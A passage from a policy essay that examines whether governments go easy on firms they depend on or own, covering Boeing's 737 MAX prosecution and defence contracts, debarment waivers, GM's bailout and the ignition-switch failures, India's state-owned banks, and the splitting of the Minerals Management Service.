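| Date | Safety and criminal enforcement | Defence award |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | | T-7 training jet, up to $9.2 billion |
| March 2019 | FAA grounds the 737 MAX after the second crash | |
| November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding | |
| January 2021 | Deferred prosecution agreement | 15 KC-46 tankers, $2.1 billion |
| January 2024 | FAA caps 737 MAX production | |
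| May 2024 | Justice Department finds a breach | |
| December 2024 | Judge rejects the guilty plea | |
| March 2025 | Judge sets a trial date | F-47 fighter, more than $20 billion |
| May 2025 | Agreement not to prosecute | |
| November 2025 | Judge dismisses the charge | 15 KC-46 tankers, $2.5 billion |

Boeing wins defence orders so often that some were likely to coincide with events in the case. The F-47 fighter contract is more informative because the Air Force could have chosen another supplier. President Trump announced on 21 March 2025 that Boeing had beaten Lockheed Martin for the contract, four days before O'Connor scheduled the fraud trial. The pending charge evidently did not deter the Air Force, which will now depend on Boeing for a fighter for decades. The award does not show that prosecutors considered this dependence.

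### Debarment and its waivers

The government can stop buying from a company it considers untrustworthy. Debarment excludes a contractor from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years, and suspension does so temporarily while an investigation or court case continues. One agency's decision binds the others. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, officials may use these measures only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. They don't have to use them, even after a conviction.

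The regulation gives agencies several ways to keep buying from a company. An official can limit the exclusion to one division, and agencies can usually let existing contracts run. The head of an agency can waive the exclusion by recording a "compelling reason", such as an urgent need or the lack of another supplier. A company can also remain eligible by signing an administrative agreement that commits it to reforms.

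GAO's *Federal Procurement* (2005), by Congress's auditors, counted 262 suspensions and 590 debarments at six agencies in the 2004 fiscal year. But large firms are seldom excluded from federal contracts. Amey, in *Suspension and debarment*, found no large contractor among the 43,000 people and companies then excluded, though his research found 280 cases of actual or alleged misconduct by the ten largest contractors between 1990 and 2003. Some large firms may have avoided exclusion by reforming, and Amey works for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that wants stricter enforcement.

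These rules affect how much Boeing gained by avoiding a guilty plea. The current regulation treats some admissions of guilt in deferred prosecution agreements as equivalent to a conviction, so officials can consider debarment without a trial. A felony conviction has stricter consequences. According to Mondaq, since 2012 Congress has barred agencies from spending money on contracts with a company convicted in the past 24 months unless an agency has considered excluding it and decided that this is unnecessary. To keep buying from Boeing after a guilty plea, the government would therefore have had to decide openly that exclusion was unnecessary.

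Few observers expected it to decide otherwise. After the 2024 plea deal, Boeing began discussing how to preserve its Pentagon contracts, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024). Peter Reilly, a law professor who represents some of the families, doubted the plea would interfere with Boeing's federal work "at all", The Spokesman-Review reported.

### The Air Force suspends Boeing's rocket units

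The Air Force had tried to exclude part of Boeing two decades earlier. In July 2003 it announced that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a 1998 competition to launch government satellites. The Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units and moved seven launches to Lockheed, which cut Boeing's share from 19 launches to 12 and doubled Lockheed's to 14. It also disqualified Boeing from three other launches, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003).

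The Air Force granted its first waiver within weeks of the suspension, to extend a Boeing contract for rockets that launch GPS satellites. In September it granted a second, so that Boeing could launch a spy satellite. That satellite had to go up from the West Coast, where Lockheed had no launch pad, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). Peter Teets, the Air Force under secretary, said Boeing was the only provider able to meet the mission's requirements. In August 2004 the Air Force granted a third waiver, for $54 million of GPS launches.

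This is the clearest evidence in Boeing's record that dependence weakened a penalty. For the same offence, and under the same official, Boeing lost launches that Lockheed could carry out but kept the West Coast launch that Lockheed could not. Teets publicly gave the lack of another supplier as the reason.

The sanction was still severe. The Air Force had planned to suspend the units for 60 to 90 days, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*, but kept the ban for 20 months, the longest for any major defence contractor. The Air Force also let Lockheed develop a West Coast launch site, at an estimated cost of $220 million, so that it would not need Boeing there. When Teets lifted the ban in March 2005, he required an outside compliance officer and said that the country needed two launch systems. Excluding Boeing permanently would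 have left Lockheed as the only supplier, with even more power over its customer.

In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the documents case and other allegations. The Air Force cited a "compelling national interest" in letting the company continue to compete for contracts. In December of that year, Boeing and Lockheed merged their government launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, which had almost no competition for large military launches until SpaceX qualified in 2015.

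### Grounding and production limits

Boeing did face serious sanctions after the MAX crashes, mostly from the FAA. The 20-month grounding cost the company roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the criminal penalty of 2021. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, below Boeing's target of about 50, and stationed more inspectors in its factories. It raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. The FAA's fines were much smaller. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million penalty for safety violations around the time of the accident.

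However, the FAA grounded the MAX only on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so. The comparison is useful because the Chinese and European governments depend less on Boeing's weapons, though Europe also has an interest in protecting Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The delay of a day or two may only mean that the FAA wanted to see data first.

None of these measures interrupted the supply of military aircraft. The Pentagon does not fly the MAX, so grounding it had little effect on the armed forces, but debarring the whole company could have affected most of their fleets. If defence needs influenced enforcement, one would expect the government to treat the airliner harshly and the company mildly, as it did. But the difference may also have arisen because the FAA has a narrower job than the Justice Department and was under intense public pressure to act.

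### Other explanations for the leniency

The government defended the 2025 agreement by citing the risk of losing at trial. In 2022 a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee charged over the MAX. O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the offence. But the confession was part of the 2021 agreement, so it is weak evidence of how strong the case was before then. In 2021 prosecutors may well have doubted that they could convict the company.

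Relatives of more than 110 victims supported the 2025 agreement, supported a settlement in general, or did not oppose the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025). Other families had asked for a trial throughout.

Boeing has about 170,000 employees, and its suppliers have many more. Justice Department guidelines tell prosecutors to consider the harm that a conviction would do to innocent workers. This concern can lead to leniency even when a firm has no military importance, as it did when HSBC, a bank, received a deferred prosecution agreement for money-laundering failures in 2012. Boeing is also one of two suppliers of large airliners, so airlines would suffer if it failed.

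A staff shortage explains the first agreement better than the second. *Nosedive* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) argues that deferred prosecution lets an office without the people or money for a deep investigation "declare a victory". By 2025 the department had a confession and a trial date only weeks away, so the remaining work should have required far less staff and money.

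Boeing has also influenced officials in more ordinary ways. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, went to prison after negotiating a job with Boeing while handling its contracts, and she admitted favouring the company. GAO's *Air Force Procurement* (2005) upheld protests from rival firms over her role. Her case is evidence of bias in purchasing rather than safety enforcement, and no similar evidence has emerged about the MAX prosecution.

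The Justice Department also issued a new general policy on corporate monitors on 12 May 2025, the same day its negotiators and Boeing reached the outline of their deal. Under the policy, prosecutors had to consider whether a company already faced other government oversight, and the department cited the FAA's inspectors as a reason for not requiring a monitor at Boeing. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Qatar, the state airline agreed to buy up to 210 Boeing jets. The president was promoting Boeing's airliners abroad while his prosecutors were deciding its case, which would be a reason for leniency even if the company made no weapons.

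### What would prove that dependence mattered

Boeing's treatment looks unusual beside the prosecutions of Toyota and Volkswagen, neither of which is a major Pentagon supplier. Boeing's 2021 penalty was much smaller than either carmaker's, and it avoided an independent monitor both then and in 2025. Toyota, like Boeing, received a deferred prosecution agreement, so companies can get one without military contracts. But Toyota, which had misled the public about cars that accelerated unexpectedly, paid a $1.2 billion penalty in 2014 and accepted a monitor. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included conspiring to defraud the United States by cheating emissions tests. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and also had a monitor.

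Two comparisons are too few to prove that defence contracts made the difference. Volkswagen's deception lasted longer and involved more senior people, while the Justice Department attributed Boeing's to two employees. A stronger test would compare many companies that had deceived safety regulators in similarly serious ways, and check whether the Pentagon's irreplaceable suppliers got lower penalties than companies it could replace. It would also need cases where a buyer with alternatives acted harshly, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

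The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) lists seven considerations, including Boeing's compliance work and its payments to families, and none concerns military supply. An official list would probably leave out an awkward reason, so the omission proves little. Internal records would be more direct evidence. In 2024 a defence official told the trade publication Airforce Technology that the Justice Department had advised the Pentagon, including the Air Force, about the Boeing matter, according to an article carried by Airport Technology. Such contact is normal when a major contractor may plead guilty. If the Pentagon had replied by asking prosecutors to avoid a conviction, and they had then changed their recommendation, that would be strong evidence that dependence on Boeing affected the outcome, but no such reply is public.

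## Governments as owners of a carmaker and of banks: General Motors and India

From July 2009 the US government owned most of General Motors (GM), and its road safety agency regulated the company's cars. The agency failed to find a defect in GM cars that killed more than a hundred people, while officials were publicly attacking GM's rival Toyota over safety. In India the government has owned most of the banking industry since 1969, when it nationalised 14 large banks. Indian law gives the banking regulator fewer powers over state-owned banks than over private ones.

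### The rescue of GM

GM ran short of money in the financial crisis of 2008 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. A new government-backed company bought its factories and brands and kept the name. The Treasury lent GM and Chrysler $62 billion for restructuring, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009). In return it received, among other things, 60.8% of the new GM's shares. It cut its stake to about a third of the company when GM went public in November 2010, and sold its last shares in December 2013. By then it had recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put into GM.

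At GM's market value of $54.4 billion in December 2010, a 61% holding would have been worth $33.2 billion, and a 2% fall in the share price would have reduced its value by about $660 million. The same percentage fall would have cost slightly more on the 5% stake in OpenAI that officials discussed in 2026. But GM mattered much more politically, because President Obama campaigned on the rescue in 2012.

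The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, investigates vehicle defects and can fine manufacturers or order recalls. The rescue did not change NHTSA's legal powers over GM.

### How far the Treasury stayed out of GM's affairs

With 61% of the shares, the Treasury could have outvoted all of GM's other owners. GAO reported that the administration promised to manage its holdings in a "hands-off, commercial manner", vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors, and sell as soon as possible. It did not plan to take part in daily management. By contrast, the government has agreed to generally vote its later Intel stake with that company's board.

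The government had already made some of the biggest decisions before this policy applied. In March 2009 the administration forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and the Treasury chose the new company's first directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). The government also required changes to executive pay.

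Treasury officials seem to have kept the promise better as time passed. *The Invisible Hand Of The United States Treasury* (The Truth About Cars, 2010) reports that Wagoner's successor, Fritz Henderson, faced far more interference, including over his plan to move the company's headquarters, than Ed Whitacre, who replaced him in December 2009. GM also dropped a planned advertisement featuring the Republican politician Sarah Palin, apparently without any instruction from the Treasury. Managers who want to please an owner can guess what it would dislike, and so can officials in other departments.

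The promise did not bind Congress. Senators summoned GM and Chrysler to a hearing in June 2009 and attacked them for closing dealerships, according to Truth on the Market's *Government Ownership of GM* (2009). Senator Amy Klobuchar persuaded GM to keep a large dealership in Minnesota open, and Representative Gabrielle Giffords did the same for one in Tucson that had sold 750 cars in a year, according to The Truth About Cars' *Government Motors Revealed* (2009). That December, Congress passed a law that let rejected dealers seek arbitration. These accounts come from critics of the rescue, but Giffords confirmed her part, saying she had only helped GM focus on the case.

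Politicians interfered to protect jobs and businesses in their own districts, which a recall does not usually threaten. None of this interference concerned safety. In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) doubted that trusts, separate management companies or the courts could do much to control political interference. They saw a choice between inventing new forms of accountability and selling the shares quickly.

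### The suspicion about Toyota and GM

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals. In February 2010 Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, told a congressional hearing that owners of the affected cars should "stop driving" them. He withdrew the remark within hours, but Toyota's share price had already fallen. NHTSA fined Toyota $48.8 million that year, and Toyota paid a $1.2 billion criminal penalty in 2014.

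At the time, several of GM's own small cars had a defective ignition switch that turned so easily that a knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position. This stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

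| Date | Treasury's share of GM | GM's ignition switch | Toyota |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | None | NHTSA declines to investigate air bag failures | |
| April 2009 | None, but GM relies on federal loans | NHTSA opens an inquiry into a fatal crash | |
| February 2010 | 61% | Staff read the crash findings but report nothing | LaHood tells owners to stop driving |
| 2012–2013 | A third, falling to zero | NHTSA reviews one of 13 relevant field reports | |
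| February–March 2014 | None | GM begins its recall | $1.2 billion penalty |
| September 2015 | None | $900 million penalty | |

Critics expected favouritism from the start. WardsAuto's *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler* quotes analyst McAlinden asking how the government could resist "favoring its own companies". After the recall, The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014) contrasted the crackdown on Toyota with the years in which the government left GM alone. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* argued that news of a cover-up during the rescue would have been a political disaster, and that the administration had the power and a motive to damage a largely non-union competitor.

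These critics were right that LaHood had a motive to favor GM, Toyota's main American rival, because he served in an administration that owned most of it. Any comment he made on Toyota therefore raised the question of whom he was trying to help. Brookings' *Capture by "Main Street"* (2010) made this point during the Toyota crisis, warning that the government would lack credibility if it blamed only Toyota. An official with no interest in GM might have given owners the same advice, but the public could not tell whether that interest had influenced LaHood's.

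### Testing the suspicion

NHTSA had declined to investigate the GM cars before the government owned any part of the company. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an employee who screened complaints proposed in September 2007 investigating air bags that had failed to open in two GM models, the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal linked the problem to 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected it that November, believing the air bags had stayed shut because the drivers wore no seat belts and the cars had left the road.

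In June 2007, GM sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report that identified the ignition switch as a possible cause of the air bag failure in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report without noting the link. The agency's head of enforcement wrote that the proposal to investigate "looks like one we want to jump on", but the employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008 and nobody took over.

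The agency behaved much the same way while the government owned shares in GM. In February 2010, the month of LaHood's remark, two employees read the findings on another fatal Cobalt crash and neither reported them. One did not consider it his job, and the other worked on engines and speed control. A third employee considered reviving the 2007 proposal but gave up when an air bag specialist found that the rate of complaints was falling. In 2012 GM began sending its field reports in a newer file format that NHTSA's software could not read. Staff noticed only after the recall that they had not read most of the relevant reports.

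In 2013 and early 2014 NHTSA received 926 complaints about the cars that GM later recalled, and the first screener forwarded only 27 of them, or 3%, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. This gap is weak support for the critics, because the same man screened every manufacturer's complaints, about 330 a day, and gave engine problems low priority. A complaint about a stalling car would have ranked low whoever had made the car.

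Other manufacturers benefited from the same weaknesses. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA asked one carmaker about inconsistencies in its reports, but it took no enforcement action until the company admitted in October 2014 to leaving out about 1,700 death and injury claims. A maker of recreational vehicles continued not to report for nearly ten years after NHTSA noticed the failure. Every safety-defect recall of passenger vehicles between 2000 and 2011 was formally voluntary, according to GAO's *Auto Safety* (2011).

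Regulators had also been lenient with Toyota for years before 2010. According to Steinzor (2015), in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"*, complaints about sudden acceleration in its cars went back to 2000, yet NHTSA never subpoenaed the company's records in more than six years of reviews. Steinzor blames a shortage of money and expertise, with only 51 people in the defects office, and the movement of staff between the agency and the industry. Between 1999 and 2010, 40 officials left NHTSA for industry jobs. The government became strict with Toyota after a family's last phone call made the defect notorious, but no comparable event drew attention to the Cobalt.

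GM also made its defect harder to find. The engineer responsible for the switch approved it although it was weaker than the specification. He later changed the design without changing the part number, so company investigators who compared old and new cars did not know that the switches were different. A plaintiff's expert eventually took the switches apart and found the difference. GM engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and avoided the word "stall" because it might suggest a need for a recall.

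In September 2014 Republicans on a House committee concluded that NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before the recall. They said the agency misunderstood how vehicles worked and failed to share information, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014). Many Republicans had opposed the rescue and would have gained from showing that it led regulators to protect GM, so their emphasis on incompetence is some evidence against that explanation.

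The 2007 decision does not fully clear the government. NHTSA may have overlooked the problem through incompetence in 2007, and government ownership of GM could have given it a second reason to do so in 2010. But ownership would have added little, because the agency was already doing nothing. Nobody has produced a message from the Treasury or the White House asking NHTSA to leave GM alone, and the employees who made the 2010 decisions were junior staff with no role in the rescue.

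The Treasury had already sold its GM shares when the company was penalized, so the government no longer had a stake to protect. NHTSA fined GM $35 million in 2014, the legal maximum at the time, and GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case. The settlement was smaller than Toyota's, although more deaths were linked to GM's defect. Prosecutors credited GM's cooperation.

### The tax losses

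The Treasury's treatment of GM's past losses is a much clearer case of a government favouring a company it owned. According to *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2011), old GM had built up losses of about $45 billion, which the new company could set against its later profits. GM valued the resulting tax savings at about $18 billion in its accounts. Analysts at J. P. Morgan thought they were worth about $12 billion, because GM would need years of profits to use the losses.

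Section 382 of the tax code exists to stop profitable companies from buying failing ones for their losses. It applies when large shareholders increase their combined ownership by more than 50 percentage points within three years, and the law treats many small investors as one large shareholder. After that, the company can use only a limited amount of its old losses each year:

annual limit = value of the company's shares before the change × long-term tax-exempt interest rate

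With shares worth $54.4 billion and an interest rate of 4%, GM could have used about $2.2 billion of its losses a year. It would have needed about 20 years to use them all, and US law at the time cancelled most losses after 20 years. GM could even have been left with none, because a company that keeps its losses in bankruptcy under one special provision forfeits them all if its ownership changes again within two years.

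Selling the Treasury's 61% to the public could easily have triggered the limit. Investors would have foreseen this and paid less for the shares. In January 2010, six months after acquiring the shares, the Treasury issued Notice 2010-2, under which its sale of stock would not by itself count as an increase in the public's ownership. The tax code contained no such exception for shares the government had owned.

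The notice raised the price of the Treasury's own shares and lowered its future tax revenue. If the losses were worth $12 billion, about $7.3 billion would have gone to the Treasury as a shareholder and $4.7 billion to the other owners, including about $2.1 billion to the health fund for retired members of the car workers' union, which owned 17.5% of GM. Ramseyer and Rasmusen calculate that the Treasury appeared to have lost 15% of the money it lent GM but actually lost 39%, counting the tax relief as a cost. They accuse the administration of hiding the cost of the rescue and rewarding its political supporters.

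The Treasury replied that the rule had never been meant for this situation. In *Just the Facts*, McMahon, the department's acting head of tax policy, pointed out that the government pays no tax and had not bought GM for its losses. The first of these notices also dated from 2008, under President Bush. The Treasury's reading of the law's purpose is reasonable, but a private investor that had rescued GM and sold it to the public would have faced the limit, even with equally innocent motives.

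In *Can the Treasury Exempt its Own Companies from Tax?*, a reply to Ramseyer and Rasmusen, Benmelech (2011) agreed that the Treasury "wore two hats" but thought the tax relief might have paid for itself. If GM had failed, a federal agency would have had to take over much of its pension bill, and more of its retirees would have relied on public health insurance. This is a good argument for letting GM keep its losses during the bankruptcy, which Ramseyer and Rasmusen accept was lawful, but a weaker one for Notice 2010-2, unless GM's creditors had been counting on the notice when they agreed to the rescue.

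The Treasury both issued the tax notice and held the GM shares. One secretary oversaw the officials who wrote tax guidance and those who would sell the stock, whereas NHTSA's staff worked in a different department and gained nothing from GM's share price. The notice was also hard to challenge because, as Ramseyer and Rasmusen explain, nobody has standing to sue over another taxpayer's relief. They propose giving members of Congress that right.

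The rescue also gave GM a benefit that did affect safety. The bankruptcy sale shielded the new company from many lawsuits over cars the old one had made, and GM used this protection against people suing over the ignition switch. Lawsuits are a second check on carmakers when the regulator fails, as when one led to the discovery of the redesigned switch. In 2016 an appeals court removed much of the protection in these cases, because GM had known about the defect and had not told the owners before the sale.

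### India's state-owned banks and the Punjab National Bank fraud

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state-owned bank, disclosed that employees at a Mumbai branch had issued unauthorised guarantees for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. Overseas banks had lent about $1.8 billion relying on these guarantees. The employees had sent them through SWIFT, the international bank messaging system, without entering them in the bank's records.

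Arun Jaitley, India's finance minister, complained that the country's regulators, unlike its politicians, are not accountable. He was referring to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Its governor, Urjit Patel, replied in a speech on 14 March, according to Bhattacharya's *Face-off or glasnost?*. In *Banking Regulatory Powers Should Be Ownership Neutral*, Patel (2018) said that the law gave the RBI less power to act against state-owned banks than against private ones.

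The RBI could remove a private bank's directors and managers, replace its whole board, force it to merge, revoke its licence or have it liquidated, but it had none of these powers over state-owned banks. Parliament had not applied the relevant sections of the Banking Regulation Act to state banks, and they did not need an RBI licence. The finance ministry appointed their boards and chief executives, a system Patel called "dual regulation". The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had criticised the arrangement in a 2017 assessment, before the fraud came to light.

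Patel argued that criminal prosecution, investors and the regulator can each deter bank fraud. Prosecutions in India take years. Investors can punish a private bank by withdrawing money or refusing it new capital, but the creditors of a state bank expect the government to pay if it fails. State banks therefore need stricter regulation than private ones, but Indian law regulated them less strictly. Patel thought this might be because the government had nationalised the banks to gain complete control over lending.

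When the RBI put weak state banks under special restrictions, some of their chief executives told the press that business would go on as usual, because the government, not the RBI, decided how long they kept their jobs.

Finance ministry officials replied that the RBI already had enough power. The RBI did have the power to inspect state banks, issue binding instructions, fine them and nominate a director to their boards, and the government had to consult it before appointing a chief executive. But it could not dismiss anyone at a state bank, whereas at a private bank it could do so without waiting for the owner. The government could dismiss state bank executives, and in August 2018 it dismissed a former head of Punjab National Bank.

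Equal powers probably would not have stopped this fraud, though. The RBI had spotted the weakness in how banks used SWIFT and sent them three circulars about it in 2016. Punjab National Bank did not follow the instructions, and the RBI did not find out in time. It could not have dismissed managers for disobedience it did not know about. Patel also had a reason to stress the gaps in the law, because the RBI was under attack, and he conceded that frauds happen in both public and private banks.

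### Bad loans and the dispute over lending limits

Bad loans were a much larger problem than fraud. Patel put the banks' troubled loans at more than 8.5 trillion rupees, about $130 billion. By March 2018, borrowers had stopped repaying about 14.6% of loans from state-owned banks, compared with less than 5% of loans from private banks.

Weak regulation cannot explain the whole gap. State banks had lent heavily to power, steel and road projects during the boom of the 2000s, often with official encouragement, while private banks lent more to households. Strict supervision also accounted for part of the gap. In 2015 the RBI began a review that forced banks to admit which loans had gone bad, and state banks had the most unreported bad loans. The RBI could be strict about state banks' accounts even though it had no power over their managers.

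The RBI could also restrict weak banks under a system called prompt corrective action. If a bank's capital, bad loans or profits crossed set thresholds, the RBI could limit its new branches, dividends and lending. By 2018 the RBI had put 11 of the 21 state-owned banks under the system, and in May that year it barred one of them, Dena Bank, from making new loans.

The government wanted the RBI to relax the restrictions. Ministers argued that the restrictions were depriving small businesses of credit, and a general election was due in spring 2019. The RBI argued that a bank with too little capital should not grow, because taxpayers would pay for its next losses. In October Viral Acharya, a deputy governor, publicly warned against undermining a central bank's independence. The government began consultations under section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act, which lets it give the RBI instructions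 and which no government was known to have used. Patel resigned on 10 December, citing personal reasons.

His successor, Shaktikanta Das, was a former finance ministry official. Within three months the RBI had released five state-owned banks from the restrictions. The government, as the banks' owner, may have overruled the regulator, but it had also put new capital into them, which the rules were meant to bring about. The RBI released the other restricted state banks later, the last in 2022. The pressure on the RBI is well documented, but its effect on individual decisions is harder to establish.

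The RBI treated weak private banks differently in the same period. In September 2018 it refused to let Rana Kapoor, the co-founder of Yes Bank, stay on as chief executive beyond January 2019. In March 2020 it replaced the bank's board and arranged a rescue led by the State Bank of India. That November it forced Lakshmi Vilas Bank to merge with the Indian arm of Singapore's DBS. The government, not the RBI, decided on the mergers that reduced the number of state banks to 12 by 2020.

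### What has changed in law

After Patel's speech, an RBI deputy governor said the central bank would discuss changes to the law with the government, according to Firstpost's *Need to correct legal asymmetry in central bank's policing powers*. Patel had complained of a similar division of powers at co-operative banks, which state governments partly controlled, and in 2020 Parliament gave the RBI much more authority over them, including over their boards. A 2025 amendment let state-owned banks set their auditors' pay but left in place the exemptions Patel had listed.

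Meanwhile the banks recovered, and by March 2025 the share of bad loans at state-owned banks had fallen to about 2.6%, not far above the private banks' figure. The government had put about 3.1 trillion rupees into the state-owned banks between 2016 and 2021, the banks had written off many old loans, and a new bankruptcy law had helped them collect on others. Since the RBI's powers over them had hardly changed, unequal powers cannot have been the main cause of the bad loans. But the recovery has removed most of the pressure to change the law on those powers before the next crisis.

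### A temporary stake and a permanent exemption

The Treasury's stake in GM could have weakened safety regulation only if an official had acted on it, by asking NHTSA to hold back or by guessing that the White House would prefer it. NHTSA kept every power over GM that it had over other carmakers, and the Treasury lost its incentive as a shareholder to protect GM when it sold its shares in 2013. In India, the finance ministry can protect a state bank's managers without influencing the regulator, because the RBI cannot remove them if the ministry leaves them in place.

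The Indian exemption is easy to see because it is written in the statute, and international assessors criticised it in a published report. By contrast, outsiders had to reconstruct NHTSA's reasons from its files years later, and they still cannot rule out a quiet influence. India has kept its exemption even though it is public. NDTV's *Dissecting Urjit Patel's Outburst* expected state ownership to continue because the government uses the banks to reach poorer customers, and a government that intends to stay in banking has little reason to give up its control over the managers.

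A government's plan to sell its stake creates a separate conflict of interest. The Treasury wanted to leave GM quickly and recover as much money as it could, so it cared about the share price on the dates it sold, and it issued Notice 2010-2 ten months before the first sale. A permanent owner lacks this reason to raise the share price, but it has more time to use the company for its own purposes, as the Indian government did when it directed bank lending.

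IDBI Bank shows how much a bank's legal category matters. It was the one exception on Patel's list, because its articles of association let the RBI remove its chief executive. In January 2019 the government-owned Life Insurance Corporation bought 51% of IDBI, and the government kept most of the rest. The RBI then reclassified it as a private bank, although the state still controlled nearly all of its shares.

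## Offshore oil: dividing revenue from safety in the United States and Norway

The US government has never owned an offshore oil company, but it owns the seabed beyond state waters. Companies bid for leases to drill there and pay royalties, a share of the value of what they produce. The government therefore earns more when it allows more drilling, much as it earns more from its fee on Nvidia's sales to China when it licenses more of them. Until 2010 one agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), sold the leases, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Norway owns most of an oil company, now called Equinor, but it divided the work among separate bodies in 1972, a year after it began producing oil.

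### What the Deepwater Horizon commission found

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had been a weak regulator for years.

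A 1978 law required the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil along with the protection of workers and the environment. Politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, and according to the commission these pressures often led MMS to put development first. The agency had separate divisions for collecting money and overseeing drilling, but both answered to the same director.

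A single lease sale off Alaska in 2008 attracted high bids of $2.6 billion, more than 100 times the $23 million MMS had for inspections in fiscal 2010, according to Rigzone's *MMS Toughens Oversight of O&G Ops*. After inflation, the agency's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation had stayed flat or fallen for twenty years. Over roughly the same period, the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 to 602. MMS had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf, and almost half of inspectors surveyed after the spill said they had not received enough training.

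MMS had also abandoned or delayed rules that companies disliked. Under several administrations it tried to make operators manage all their work, including their contractors' work, under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and the agency adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. It also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but gave up when the White House budget office agreed with companies that this would cost too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which led the commission to suspect that many injuries went unreported.

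It is uncertain whether better rules would have saved the rig. The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, each with a safer alternative. Seven of the nine decisions saved time. MMS had approved only one, on the depth of a cement plug, so more careful permit reviews would have caught few of the others. A rule on safety management might have done more, because most of the decisions concerned how BP and its contractors planned and checked their work.

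The wish for revenue does not fully explain the weakness of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). An agency that cared mainly about income would have been strict about what companies owed, yet the industry also blocked new rules on how to value royalties, and a drafting mistake in some leases was costing the government tens of billions of dollars. MMS seems to have habitually given way to companies, even when this cost the Treasury money. Congress paid little attention to the risks of deepwater drilling, and no member had introduced a bill on them before the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

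### The division of the Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's division in May 2010. Royalty collection moved to its own office that October, and a year later leasing and safety became separate bureaus. In July 2026 the department merged those two bureaus again:

| Task | Until 2010 | From October 2011 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling leases, environmental reviews | MMS | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
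| Safety rules, inspections, enforcement | MMS | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Collecting royalties | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

The commission called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but did not think it would protect safety officials from pressure to raise production and revenue. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within the Interior Department. The president would appoint a director with a technical background, subject to Senate approval, for a term of five or six years. The agency would pay its engineers on a scale like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

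The commission also wanted oil companies to pay for their regulators, so that future Congresses would have less reason to cut the budget. Inspection fees then covered about 3% of the agency's costs, whereas telecommunications companies paid almost all of their regulator's costs. A regulator funded by fees can lose income when its industry shrinks, which gives it a small interest in the industry's growth. But the fees would have been tiny compared with the lease revenue that was already creating pressure.

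Congress raised the inspection fees but did not create the independent agency. Salazar had moved the leasing and safety staff into separate bureaus, but both bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, and the new safety bureau's director had no fixed term.

### Inspection and enforcement after the division

Soon after the new bureaus opened, GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed inspections in the Gulf from 2000 to September 2011 (*Oil and Gas Management*, 2012). Inspectors routinely found violations, but for about half of these the department's database did not show when they had found the problem or when the company had fixed it. Dangerous faults could therefore have continued for long periods without the department knowing. MMS and its immediate successor carried out almost all of these inspections, but the new bureau inherited the database. In 2016 GAO concluded that the bureau's restructuring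 had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

The government did tighten its rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the heavy seabed valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. However, the rule on safety management came out in September 2010, before any of the three new bodies existed. As with nuclear power after Three Mile Island, the stricter rules were due more to the accident than to the reorganisation.

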